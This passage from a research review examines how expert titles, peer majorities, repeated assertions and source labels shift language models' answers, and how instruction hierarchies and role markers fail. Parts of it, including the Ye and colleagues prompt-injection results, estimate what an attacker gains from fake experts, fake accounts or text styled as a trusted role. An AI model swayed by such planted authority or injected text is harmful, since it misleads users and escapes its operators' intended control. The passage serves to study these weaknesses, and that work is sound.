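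It is tempting to call this gullible, but a model that hears from nine experts ought to reconsider. Some of Bajaj and Tiganj's other measurements help to judge how much. For Llama 3.3 70B, they recorded the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. When the sources were wrong, nine experts shifted the log-odds towards their answer by an average of 7.97, nine other models by 3.70, and nine friends by 2.31. Probability theory gives the shift that a set of sources deserves. If *n* independent sources are each right with probability *p*, it is

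shift = n × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

With *n* set to 9, Llama's behaviour implies a reliability *p* of about 71% for an expert, 60% for another language model and 56% for a friend. Real experts would be at least that reliable on a reading-comprehension question. Nine people seldom judge independently, which would justify a smaller shift, but Llama's trust in experts isn't obviously excessive. The problem is that Llama gave this trust in response to a sentence about experts who didn't exist.

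Friends and other models appeared equally influential when Bajaj and Tiganj counted Llama's final answers, but the other models shifted the log-odds considerably more. The counts missed this difference because Llama was usually too confident for either shift to change its answer.

#### One expert against one model

In a second experiment, the user reported one human's answer and one language model's answer, which always disagreed. Bajaj and Tiganj looked at the cases in which the tested model changed the answer it had given alone. On BoolQ, the model switched to the human's answer in 91.2% of these cases when the human was an expert, but in only 39.8% when the human was a friend.

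Those percentages describe a small set of cases, because the models switched on only 7.12% of items in the expert version and 4.08% in the friend version. Multiplying the two figures for each version shows that the models switched to the human's answer on about 6.5% of all items when the human was an expert and 1.6% when the human was a friend.

The same results show a redirection effect on BoolQ, where changing "friend" to "domain expert" raised the human's chance of winning by 6.7 points. Every question appeared twice, once with the human right and once with the human wrong, so a human with no influence would match the final answer half the time. The expert gained 6.5% of items and lost 0.6% to the rival language model, so the final answer matched the expert's 55.9% of the time. The friend gained 1.6% and lost 2.5%, for a match rate of 49.2%.

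| Dataset | Items that moved to the expert | Items that moved to the friend | Final answer matched the expert | Final answer matched the friend | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 6.5% | 1.6% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 6.7 |
| StrategyQA | 6.7% | 1.5% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 7.3 |
| ETHICS | 10.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 45.8% | 12.1 |

The 7-point effect is modest, mainly because the models already had good answers to most of these questions. In half of the trials, the human agreed with the model's own answer, so there was nothing to change. In the other half, the expert changed the answer about 13% of the time and the friend about 3%. The effect was larger on the moral questions, where the models' own answers were less secure. This fits the earlier finding that social cues have the most influence when evidence is weak.

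In these prompts, the user vouched for the experts by saying "I asked". A web page that mentions unnamed experts lacks that backing, and Bajaj and Tiganj did not test one.

### Other rankings of sources

Outside peer discussions, models often have to choose between conflicting documents. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or event, so the models had no prior knowledge of the answer. They first recorded the probability of each answer without sources, then attributed each table to a source and measured how much the probabilities changed.

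Eleven of the 13 models favoured institutions (both government agencies and newspapers) over individuals (both named people and social media users). Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second. All 13 models also tended to side with a newspaper with higher circulation or a social media account with more followers. An academic title helped only slightly in most models.

Naming any source may matter more than naming a prestigious one. In Gemma-3-4B, the only model for which Schuster and colleagues give exact figures, a government source gained 29.6 points against a table marked "No source available" but only 3.4 points against a random social media username. If other models behave similarly, an attacker would get most of the benefit by attaching any name to an unsourced claim.

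Developers can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the models. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the model's answer significantly contradicted its behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Most models also rarely chose "Can't be answered", although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

Models can defer to authority even when it is irrelevant to the question. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) tested 12 open models that accept images. Each model saw pictures and was asked which of two coloured squares matched a third, or a similar question about lines or dots. The study used only pictures that the model always got right alone, then inserted wrong replies from other participants. Models conformed more when the participants were scientists, judges or policemen, and less when they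 were children or chatbots. The more authoritative participants raised conformity by about 15% on average. Relevant expertise can't be the whole explanation, because a judge has no special skill at matching colours.

Bellina and colleagues found that seemingly irrelevant details also affected conformity. Models conformed less when the prompt described the other participants as several metres away, or their replies as several minutes old. Groups named with random letters produced the same kind of favouritism as the colours Soffer and colleagues used. Bellina and colleagues also compared public with private answers, as Bito and colleagues had done with their ballot, but used 100 wordings instead of one. Most models conformed more in public, which makes it less likely that the ballot result was due to its particular wording.

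Findings differ on how much influence AI sources have. Chatbots had less influence than unlabelled participants in Bellina and colleagues' experiment. In Bajaj and Tiganj's direct conflicts, a language model did slightly better than a friend. In Soffer and colleagues' study, AI majorities had more influence than human ones. The rest of the prompt probably explains the difference. Soffer and colleagues told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were "like you", which made AI a group the model belonged to. Bellina and colleagues used "chatbots" as a role alongside "kids" and "judges", without linking it to the model. If this explanation is right, whether a label raises or lowers a source's influence depends partly on other text in the prompt, which an outside attacker may be unable to see or change.

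#### What a title does to the agent that holds it

All of these experiments used scripted sources. When two live models talk, a title can also change the behaviour of the model that holds it. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two texts was better written. One agent was always called "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles. They sorted the titles by the type of power each implies: formal position (such as Judge), personal respect (such as Mentor) or expertise (such as Specialist).

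Choi and colleagues conclude that respect and expertise have more influence than formal position. Their GPT-4o results support this. On one set of texts, the General Public agent's agreement with its partner rose by about 2 points after hearing from a partner with a formal title, and by about 8 points after hearing from a respected partner or an expert. They describe the same ranking in DeepSeek R1, but their results don't show it. The average rise was between 8 and 12 points for every type of partner, and on the second set of texts it was largest for partners with formal titles.

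In a second, more informative experiment, Choi and colleagues took finished conversations between two General Public agents, changed only the second agent's name, and asked both agents for their verdicts again. With GPT-4o on the first set of texts, the second agent agreed with the first agent's opening verdict in 91% of cases under its original name and 54% when renamed "Judge". They infer that titled agents win mainly because they hold their position while their partner remains willing to change.

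Barkett found a similar pattern in paired copies of GPT-4.1-nano, where the copy with the senior title moved towards its partner's answer much less often than a copy of equal rank did. Some of what looks like deference to a title may therefore occur because the agent with the title is less likely to change its answer. An attacker who runs an agent can make it keep its answer without giving it a title.

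### How many agree, and whether one dissenter helps

Asch's subjects conformed about as much with three opponents as with larger groups. In most of the models Bellina and colleagues tested, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the number of participants increased towards ten, and some models ended up agreeing with the group almost every time. A few of the larger models levelled off after three or four. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found an increase with group size in recent frontier models. On questions where the model sometimes gave the peers' answer by itself, the average shift was 22 points with one peer and 49 with ten.

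Each additional fake account gives an attacker more influence unless the effect plateaus. If three accounts already have the full effect, for example, the attacker has no reason to use ten.

Evidence conflicts on whether a lone dissenter reduces conformity. Bellina and colleagues found that conformity in Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell markedly when a fifth of the participants gave the right answer, and almost vanished when half did. Soffer and colleagues, who also tested allies without group labels, found that the first ally did not reduce average conformity, which was 13.3% without an ally and 14.1% with one.

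That average combines opposite reactions. With one ally, all four models of 27 billion parameters or more conformed slightly less, by between 0.6 and 3.5 points. Five of the smaller models conformed more, with the largest rise, 9.6 points, in Qwen2.5-7B. As the researchers made more of the seven participants allies, the larger models improved at every step. The smaller ones changed little until the right answers were close to outnumbering the wrong ones.

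| Correct allies among seven participants | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B is big enough to count as one of the larger models, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The smaller models behave roughly as if they were counting votes, so one dissenting vote in seven doesn't change which answer wins.

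An older experiment complicates the link with size. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) placed a model last in a group of seven agents solving reasoning problems over several rounds. In one version, the other six answered correctly in the early rounds, then all gave the same wrong answer in the last. The earlier correct answers increased errors in some models. GPT-4o abandoned 24.4% of its correct answers when the wrong majority had no history, and 37.9% when the majority had been right in earlier rounds.

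When one of the six agents dissented, Llama3-70B made far fewer errors, as Asch's subjects did. But the error rate of Qwen2-72B, which is about the same size, rose from 30.0% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a single dissenting opinion can make conformity worse. However, they created the disagreement by having the dissenter answer wrongly in the early rounds, while the others were right, and then correctly in the last. Qwen2-72B may have been rejecting an agent with a bad record, much as Soffer and colleagues' models rejected a correct ally who lacked a safety credential.

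A dissenter can reduce a model's conformity even when the dissenter is wrong. When Zhu and colleagues added a participant who gave a different wrong answer from everyone else's, conformity fell clearly in the Llama and Gemma models they tested. It fell less in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with. In people, the effect depends more on what the dissenter says. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a 1969 experiment by Allen and Levine in which a partner who shared the subject's own answer reduced conformity on every kind of question, while a more extreme dissenter reduced it only on some.

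In nearly all of these experiments, a larger group also means more copies of its answer in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues tested the two effects separately. They set a government source against two social media users who agreed with each other, and printed the users' table once under both names. Adding the second name shifted the models toward the users by about 6 points on average, but they still preferred the government source. When the researchers instead printed the table twice under one user's name, the models shifted by 30 points and all 13 preferred the user.

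## The case that repeated text, not the speaker, moves the model

The repeated table in Schuster and colleagues' experiment raises a doubt about conformity experiments in general. A typical prompt names some speakers and also states their answer, usually several times. If the model then adopts that answer, the speakers may have had little effect.

The apparent effect of peer pressure on models may not depend on the peers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer a question, read the answers of six named peers, and answer again. When three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, the models lost 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models lost 62.9%. Hu and Qu then removed the peers from the prompt but kept the wrong answer. They tested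 six models, including the same four, and the models lost 66.5% of their correct answers.

### The same answer with and without a speaker

Hu and Qu ask each model the same multiple-choice question twice. The first time, they record the probability that the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer. They then add that answer to the conversation, insert a block of text, and ask again. In the main test, the block has six lines that all assert the same wrong option, the one the model had rated most likely among the wrong ones. They read the probabilities directly, without random sampling, so any change in them comes from what was added between the two questions.

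Their main measure is

harmful revision rate = (answers right on the first read and wrong on the second) ÷ (answers right on the first read)

The prompts assert the same answer option but vary its source, from no speaker to a panel of experts. Two other versions assert no answer. The rates below cover six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and seven sets of questions.

| Inserted text | Typical line | Correct answers lost |
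|---|---|---|
| Plain re-ask | A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Neutral filler | "Please review the question carefully." | 19.7% |
| No source | "The answer is B." | 66.5% |
| Numbered people | "Person 1: The answer is B." | 57.4% |
| Named peers | "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is B." | 66.8% |
| Expert panel | "Expert 1: The answer is B.", after a sentence introducing a panel of professors | 79.4% |

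The models lose 69 more points with the expert panel than with a plain re-ask, and the unattributed lines alone account for 56 of those points. Numbered people lowered the rate on average compared with no speaker, reducing it in four models but raising it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

### Checks on the unattributed lines

Hu and Qu tested whether any answer-shaped sentence confuses a small model by asserting an option that did not exist, such as "E" when the choices ran from A to D. The loss fell to 15.2%, so the effect depends on the asserted option being a real choice. Exact wording matters little, since six differently phrased assertions produced a loss of 65.9%. Pushing a randomly chosen wrong option instead of the most tempting one produced a loss of 60.7%. Uncertainty doesn't explain the effect either, because the unattributed lines overturned more than half of the right answers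 to which a model had given a probability above 0.99.

The researchers also put the wrong answer in sources that were clearly not people. A "retrieved reference" eliminated 80.4% of correct answers, about the same as the expert panel. An unknown web page eliminated 74.8%, and a corrupted log eliminated 67.7%.

A related test on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, kept the six lines identical and changed only a clause about their origin. The models lost 97.0% of their correct answers with no such clause, 98.7% when the clause mentioned an expert and 91.5% when it mentioned a person. They still lost 52.0% when it described the text as an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu conclude that models respond to whether text looks like evidence, and that a human voice is only one way to make it look like evidence.

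The 66.5% calls for caution for two reasons. The first is that it counts every switch from right to wrong, including switches to an option that no line asserted. When all six unattributed lines gave the right answer, models that had started with it still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% for numbered people and 15.7% for the expert panel. Nothing in those prompts favoured a wrong answer, so the inserted text must cause some switching whatever it asserts. Subtracting these rates from the ones in the table gives a better estimate of the effect of the asserted answer itself, which is 41 points with no source, 33 with numbered people and 64 with the panel. The bare assertion still has a large effect, but the panel adds 23 points to it, rather than the 13 before subtraction.

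The second problem is that the user is still present when no speaker is named. A user who shows a model six lines that read "B" and then repeats the question could seem to be hinting at B, in which case some of the effect would be sycophancy. The corrupted log doesn't rule this out, because the user still presents it.

### One line against several speakers

If each speaker counted as a vote, several different people who agree should influence a model more than one line repeated several times. Hu and Qu tested this with the same two models. The models lost 91.6% of their correct answers after a single unattributed line and 51.3% after a single named speaker. With six lines, the loss fell to 74.7% for the repeated line and rose to 62.7% for six different speakers.

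The repeated line did better at every length, but repeating it made it less effective. Hu and Qu suggest that a block of identical lines starts to look like tampering. "Repeated text" is a slightly misleading name for the cause in this setting, because stating the answer once was enough.

Repetition had the opposite effect in the study by Schuster and colleagues. When different users supplied the two copies of the table, the models shifted by 34 points on average, only about 4 points more than when one user supplied both.

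The results probably differ because Schuster and colleagues always included a rival table with a different answer, so an extra copy could change which answer the model chose. Hu and Qu's lines had no rival in the main test, and one assertion already had nearly the full effect.

Schuster and colleagues also tried telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference for the government source. Fine-tuning worked better. In Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility removed up to 79% of the bias towards repeated text and kept most of the model's preferences between sources.

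### What the sceptic concludes about attacks

On this evidence, an attacker who can insert text should just state the answer they want. Inventing a panel of professors would add 13 points on Hu and Qu's main measure, but a fake reference that mentions no people would work equally well. Attributing the answer to a single named speaker could even make it less effective. Social cues would then fail one of the conditions for a practical attack surface, that they add something to simpler methods.

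The expert panel adds even less when the model has to write its own answer. With the options hidden, Hu and Qu's two main test models lost 75.4% of their correct answers after seeing the unattributed lines, and the panel increased that loss by only 2.1 points. On multiple-choice questions, the panel had added an average of about 17 points in the same two models, so the choice of models doesn't explain the small increase.

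However, this test is noisier than the main one. In the open-ended version, simply asking the question again already turned about 49% of correct answers into incorrect ones, so the unattributed lines added only about 27 percentage points. The test also relied on another language model to judge whether each free-text answer matched the right one.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. In their setup, one agent drafts an answer with its reasoning, and a second agent reads the draft along with passages that contain the evidence. They took questions the second agent could answer correctly without the draft, gave it a wrong draft, and changed only the description of where the draft came from.

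GPT-4o-mini lost 26.6% of its correct answers when the draft was labeled as coming from a "teammate", 25.0% when it was labeled as coming from an "unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no label. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 15.6%, 12.5% and 15.6%. Kimi K2.6 lost few correct answers under any label. Without a draft, the models lost between 0% and 1.6%.

These percentages come from only 64 to 70 questions per model, so one question changes a percentage by about 1.5 points. Still, statistical tests ruled out differences of more than 5 points between most pairs of labels for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

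Gong and colleagues also took correct drafts and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. On one set of questions, this made GPT-4o-mini abandon 12 of 48 correct answers and DeepSeek V3.2 abandon 13 of 51. The stated answer therefore had an effect even when the reasoning around it supported a different answer.

But "teammate" and "unverified tool" are both weak labels, and Hu and Qu also found little variation among ordinary speakers. Between 55% and 64% of correct answers were lost whether the speakers were named individuals, numbered people, students or online participants. Only experts had a clearly different effect, and Gong and colleagues did not test an expert label.

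### Why the contrast between labels still matters

The no-source condition measures how much of the total effect occurs without a speaker, but not how much the choice of speaker matters when two parties disagree. When two agents recommend different suppliers to the purchasing assistant, both state an answer, so both gain whatever influence a bare assertion has. The redirection effect therefore depends on the difference between their labels.

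That difference is substantial in Hu and Qu's own results. Numbered people and the expert panel assert the same answer the same number of times, but the panel lowers the models' scores by 22 points more. The difference between the panel and numbered people is also more consistent across models than the difference between the panel and no source.

| Model | No source | Numbered people | Expert panel | Panel minus no source | Panel minus people |
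|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% | 21.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% | 29.7 | 20.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% | 2.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% | 1.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% | 15.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 60.9% | 95.4% | 3.6 | 34.5 |

In three of the six models, the panel adds less than 4 points over the unattributed lines. In all six, it beats numbered people by at least 12 points. Posing as a panel could therefore help an attacker a lot against ordinary named colleagues, but might gain almost nothing against an unattributed claim.

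The colour experiment by Soffer and colleagues supports the same point with much lower totals. Only the colour beside the wrong answers changed between its two versions, so the text they share can't explain the gap of about 12 points between them. This holds whatever the no-source rate for that prompt is, which nobody has measured.

Still, the 22 points do not measure redirection, because Hu and Qu never set an expert against an ordinary person in the same prompt, and in their evenly split version all six lines had the same kind of label. Qu and colleagues came closer by having peers with titles such as "team leader" give one answer while the rest gave the opposite one. Models moved to the titled peers' answer more often as the number of titled peers rose from one to five. But there were always six peers, so each additional title also moved a vote to that side. When all six peers agreed on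 a wrong answer, adding a title to one of them raised the loss only from 62.9% to 65.0%.

#### The word "expert" and the panel

The expert condition combines a tag on each line with a sentence announcing a panel of expert professors. Hu and Qu measured their effects separately on questions where the model started with less than 90% confidence. The tag alone added 1.9 points to the no-source rate, and the introductory sentence added a further 8.8. The sentence raised the rate in only 23 of 41 combinations of model and question set, so its effect varied a good deal.

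On these numbers, an attacker who can choose only a display name would gain very little by calling their account "Expert", but one who can write a sentence explaining who the contributors are would gain more. That sentence could also state the answer outright, and a sceptic could then object that the text, not the speaker, moved the model, unless rivals were stating their answers too.

#### Free-text answers

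*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) reports a result that is harder for the sceptic to explain. The same four models that Qu and colleagues used wrote answers of one to three sentences, and a separate classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported a particular false claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, average support was 14.2% without peers and 25.5% when six untitled peers backed the false claim. It rose to 39.7% when one of the six had a title, so the title added slightly more than the six peers had.

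Guerra and colleagues also tested attribution and repetition separately, by having language models rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 5. Attributing the text to named people lowered the ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points, depending on the question set, while printing it six times changed them by at most about 0.02 points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if repeated text, not the speaker, moved the model.

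The effects on quality are small, however. Adding a title lowered TruthfulQA ratings by only 0.03 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 14-point jump in support for false claims. The size of the effect evidently depends on how researchers measure it. Guerra and colleagues also caution that attribution in their prompts combines names, conversational phrasing and the apparent number of speakers.

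Hu and Qu's open-ended test found almost no benefit from an expert panel, but this one found a large benefit from a single title. Both tests used small models and scored free text automatically. It seems premature to conclude that social labels stop mattering once a model writes its own answer.

### What "normative" can mean for a model

If most of the effect remains without a speaker, it is hard to call it a wish for acceptance, even if that phrase only labels behaviour. Hu and Qu therefore attribute most of the effect to informational influence, meaning that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and give it too much weight.

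*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, the study of medical, legal and investment decisions by Zhong and colleagues, tries to separate evidence from pressure numerically. It adapts the information cascade, an experiment from behavioural economics on how people weigh a private clue against what others have decided. Each source's stated accuracy and weight give its influence on the model:

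shift in log-odds = w × ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

Here *q* is the stated accuracy and *w* is the weight, which should be 1.

The same formula can turn each weight back into an accuracy, which is how reliable the adviser would have to be to justify its influence.

| Task | Stated accuracy of every source | Weight on the private clue | Weight on the advisers | Accuracy implied by the advisers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
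| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

In the legal task, where Zhong and colleagues see normative influence, the models treated advisers with a stated accuracy of 55% as if they were right 58% of the time. In the other two tasks, they treated the advisers as less accurate than stated. The implied accuracies vary less than the stated ones. A model would produce much the same pattern without responding to pressure if it gave the stated accuracies only partial weight and otherwise defaulted to treating professional advisers as right about 60% of the time.

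The excess did affect choices when the private clue and the advisers cancelled each other out exactly. In those cases, the models sided with the private clue 61% of the time in the investment task, 54% in the medical task and 40% in the legal task.

Whether the advisers were human or AI made no difference. In the legal task, their weights were 1.553 and 1.556. Zhong and colleagues take this as some support for the view that the models reproduce statistical patterns from human text. They also say training may have taught models to give agreeable answers, and they do not decide between the two explanations.

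Researchers use "normative" for different findings. Zhong and colleagues use it when a model gives advisers more weight than their stated accuracy justifies. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* uses it when a model adopts a word it never produced when asked alone, and states that this does not mean the model feels social pressure. Either could happen with nobody watching, so the comparison of secret and public ballots by Bito and colleagues fits the original meaning better.

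## The case that the weakness is unverified identity

People in a meeting can usually see who is talking, but a language model has to infer it from a single sequence of text. Markers separate the sources, but the wording also suggests a speaker, and anyone can imitate wording. On this view, a false claim to be an expert, an invented endorsement and a planted command all exploit the model's inability to tell reliably who is speaking or how much authority they have. The dispute over repeated text then matters less, since an unattributed line is an extreme case of text whose source nobody has checked. The obvious remedy is authentication, a technical check on who sent a message.

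### Whom models are meant to obey

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. It uses "system" to mean OpenAI itself, and it calls the standing instructions a company writes for its product "developer" messages.

| Level, from highest to lowest | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which nobody can override |
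| System | OpenAI's adjustable rules and system messages |
| Developer | The company that built the product |
| User | The person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attachments and the assistant's own earlier messages |

The spec has changed since that version. The entry for an August 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes on teenagers, unsupported premises and a few other matters, but doesn't mention the ranking.

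Someone in a higher row can delegate authority to text in the bottom row. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's guidance files, so OpenAI expects the model to do that. OpenAI also expects the model to judge how much to trust each source. A guidance file in the current folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before it does anything with serious consequences.

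The spec deals with some claims of identity by making them irrelevant. In one example, a user who claims to be a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate. The model should give general arguments rather than tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be their target. In another, the model is told in a system message that it is in a "safety testing mode" where no rules apply, and it should still refuse a prohibited request. Neither response requires the model to verify identity, but this approach only works when everyone should get the same response.

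Anthropic's constitution for Claude names three principals: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. The constitution generally favors good judgment over fixed rules, but it says that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate and suit cases where flexibility would reward attempts at manipulation. Claims of identity look like such a case, because if a model gives more help to anyone who claims to be a doctor, people will learn to make that claim.

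### How six models from 2024 handled the ranking

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking in *Control Illusion* with conflicts simple enough for a program to mark the results. For example, the system message (in the older sense of the developer's standing instructions) might require at least ten sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six conflicts about language, capital letters, length and keywords, and gave each side of each conflict the higher rank in turn.

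When given only one of these constraints, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the models followed the higher-ranked one much less often, with averages from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 29.9% and GPT-4o 40.8%. The models rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama-3.1-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of responses.

These averages count a response that satisfied neither constraint as a failure. Geng and colleagues therefore also calculated

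priority adherence = R1 ÷ (R1 + R2)

where R1 is the share of responses that satisfied only the higher-ranked constraint, and R2 the share that satisfied only the lower-ranked one. Each constraint had the higher rank half the time, so a model that ignored rank and simply had favourite constraints would score 50%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.6%, which means that both strongly favoured the user's message. Perhaps they did so because it came last and contained the task. In that case, the failure had more to do with position than with any confusion about who was speaking.

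The models followed the higher-ranked constraint more often when the prompt labelled the constraints and stated in plain words which one should win. With that guidance in the user message, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 10.1% to 53.7%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 42.7% to 80.7%. All six models responded more to the guidance in the user message than in the system message. Plain words therefore conveyed rank better than the official markers did. This supports the identity view, because an outsider can write plain words but normally can't write the markers.

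These percentages are now out of date. OpenAI has since trained models on tasks that reward following the more trusted instruction, and found that this also made them more robust to prompt injections in tool output. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach that raised scores on conflict tests by about 20 points. Zeng, Lee and colleagues still wrote in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (July 2026) that frontier models often violate the hierarchy, but the evaluations they cite date from 2024 and 2025.

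### Official rank against social standing

In a later version of their paper, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in a single user message and gave them different social backing. The constraints came from a CEO and an intern, a *Nature* publication and a personal blog, or a large majority (such as 90% of surveyed experts) and a minority. They varied the order of the constraints and which one had the stronger backing. The table shows priority adherence, counting the constraint with stronger social backing as the higher-ranked one.

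| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social standing influences models more than the official separation of system and user. Every social figure is higher than the official one in its row. But the system message always came before the user's, whereas the social tests balanced the order. Much of Qwen's rise from 14.4% to 54.0% could come from removing the disadvantage of coming first.

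The results are more mixed when compared with 50%, which is a fairer baseline. Qwen barely favoured the CEO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern about two thirds of the time, and with the blog almost as often. Only majority backing pushed all three models above 50%.

This experiment also comes unusually close to measuring the redirection effect, because each prompt contains two rivals and the labels swap between them. Among responses that satisfied exactly one constraint, the effect is twice the adherence figure, minus 100. Majority backing has an effect of 56 points in GPT-4o-mini, 32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 24 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the CEO, the figures are 40, 8 and minus 35, in the same order. As with the fruit votes, though, the task had no right answer.

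### Conflicts inside the model

Models may distinguish the parties internally but fail to act on the difference. *Who is In Charge?*, a 2025 follow-up to the work by Geng and colleagues, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes predicted early in processing whether the model would follow the system, the user or neither. They detected conflicts between system and user more easily than conflicts between a majority and a minority. Yet the model resolved system–user conflicts inconsistently, while in majority–minority conflicts it nearly always sided with the majority.

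According to the paper, the model detects the conflict but has no stable rule for preferring the system. If that is right, better information about who is speaking wouldn't be enough. But the evidence is thin. A probe that predicts the outcome may only be detecting a decision the model has already reached, rather than a representation of anyone's authority. The paper also reports an attempt to strengthen the system's authority by adding a vector to the model's activity, but this boosted whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, and even a random vector increased compliance.

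Zeng and colleagues had more success with a targeted method. Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing, produce a weighted sum:

output = Σ αₜ × mₜ × vₜ

Here vₜ is the information available from position *t* in the prompt, αₜ is the attention the head gives that position, and mₜ is a multiplier that normally equals 1. The method looks for heads in which the lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the first word of the reply than the higher-ranked one. In those heads, it raises the multiplier for the higher-ranked instruction and lowers it for the lower-ranked one.

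This increased obedience to the system message from 4–18% to 70–92% in three open models, without retraining, on the conflicts that Geng and colleagues designed. The method requires information about which text belongs to which party, which the software that assembles the prompt has. The result supports the identity view, since the models followed the ranking much better once something outside them enforced the distinction between parties.

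Zeng and colleagues then used the same method to counteract social standing. The three models obeyed the CEO, the *Nature* publication or the majority in 31% to 61% of responses before the intervention and 8% to 23% afterwards. (The starting figures for majorities, 37% to 60%, suggest that the near-certain obedience in *Who is In Charge?* doesn't hold for every model, although Zeng and colleagues counted responses that satisfied neither side as failures.) The method can therefore favour the intern as easily as the system message, but somebody still has to decide whether the CEO or the intern deserves more weight.

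### Text that sounds like a trusted source

The strongest evidence that models misjudge who is speaking comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and its reply. They then trained a probe to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only how the markers changed that activity.

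The researchers then applied the probe to text whose style didn't match its marker. In the four models they tested, the probe gave user-style text marked as tool output only a 9% to 20% probability of being tool output, and mostly classified it as user text. Style influenced how the models represented the source more than the marker did, even though the probe had learned from markers alone.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, Ye and colleagues measured the confusion before the model had written anything. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. A separate test indicates that the style of the inserted text is a cause of success and not just a correlate. When the researchers reworded the text to keep its argument but remove the style it imitated, that attack's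 success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

In Ye and colleagues' agent test, ordinary planted commands succeeded 0% to 2% of the time in all but one of the models. They argue that models resist such commands by recognising familiar attacks, not by keeping track of where text came from. If so, a low attack success rate on a standard injection test could hide a weakness to attacks with new wording.

It's less clear how much of this carries over to social cues. A plain statement about who is speaking, which is similar to an invented title, can also shift the role a model perceives. But the experiments concern broad roles such as user and tool. They might explain how a stranger's web page gains the user's influence, but not why nine experts had more influence than nine friends in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, where the same user reported both.

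The experiment with two copies of GPT-4.1-nano also suggests keeping the two matters apart. The 35-point gap between senior and junior appeared when the prompts stated whose judgment takes precedence. In Barkett's pilot, the prompts described only credentials and expertise, and the gap was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Barkett interprets the later prompts as instructions about how to weigh the two sources. If so, some of the apparent deference to rank was ordinary obedience to the prompt's author, who was entitled to give the instruction, and an identity check would not have changed it.

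### What authentication would leave open

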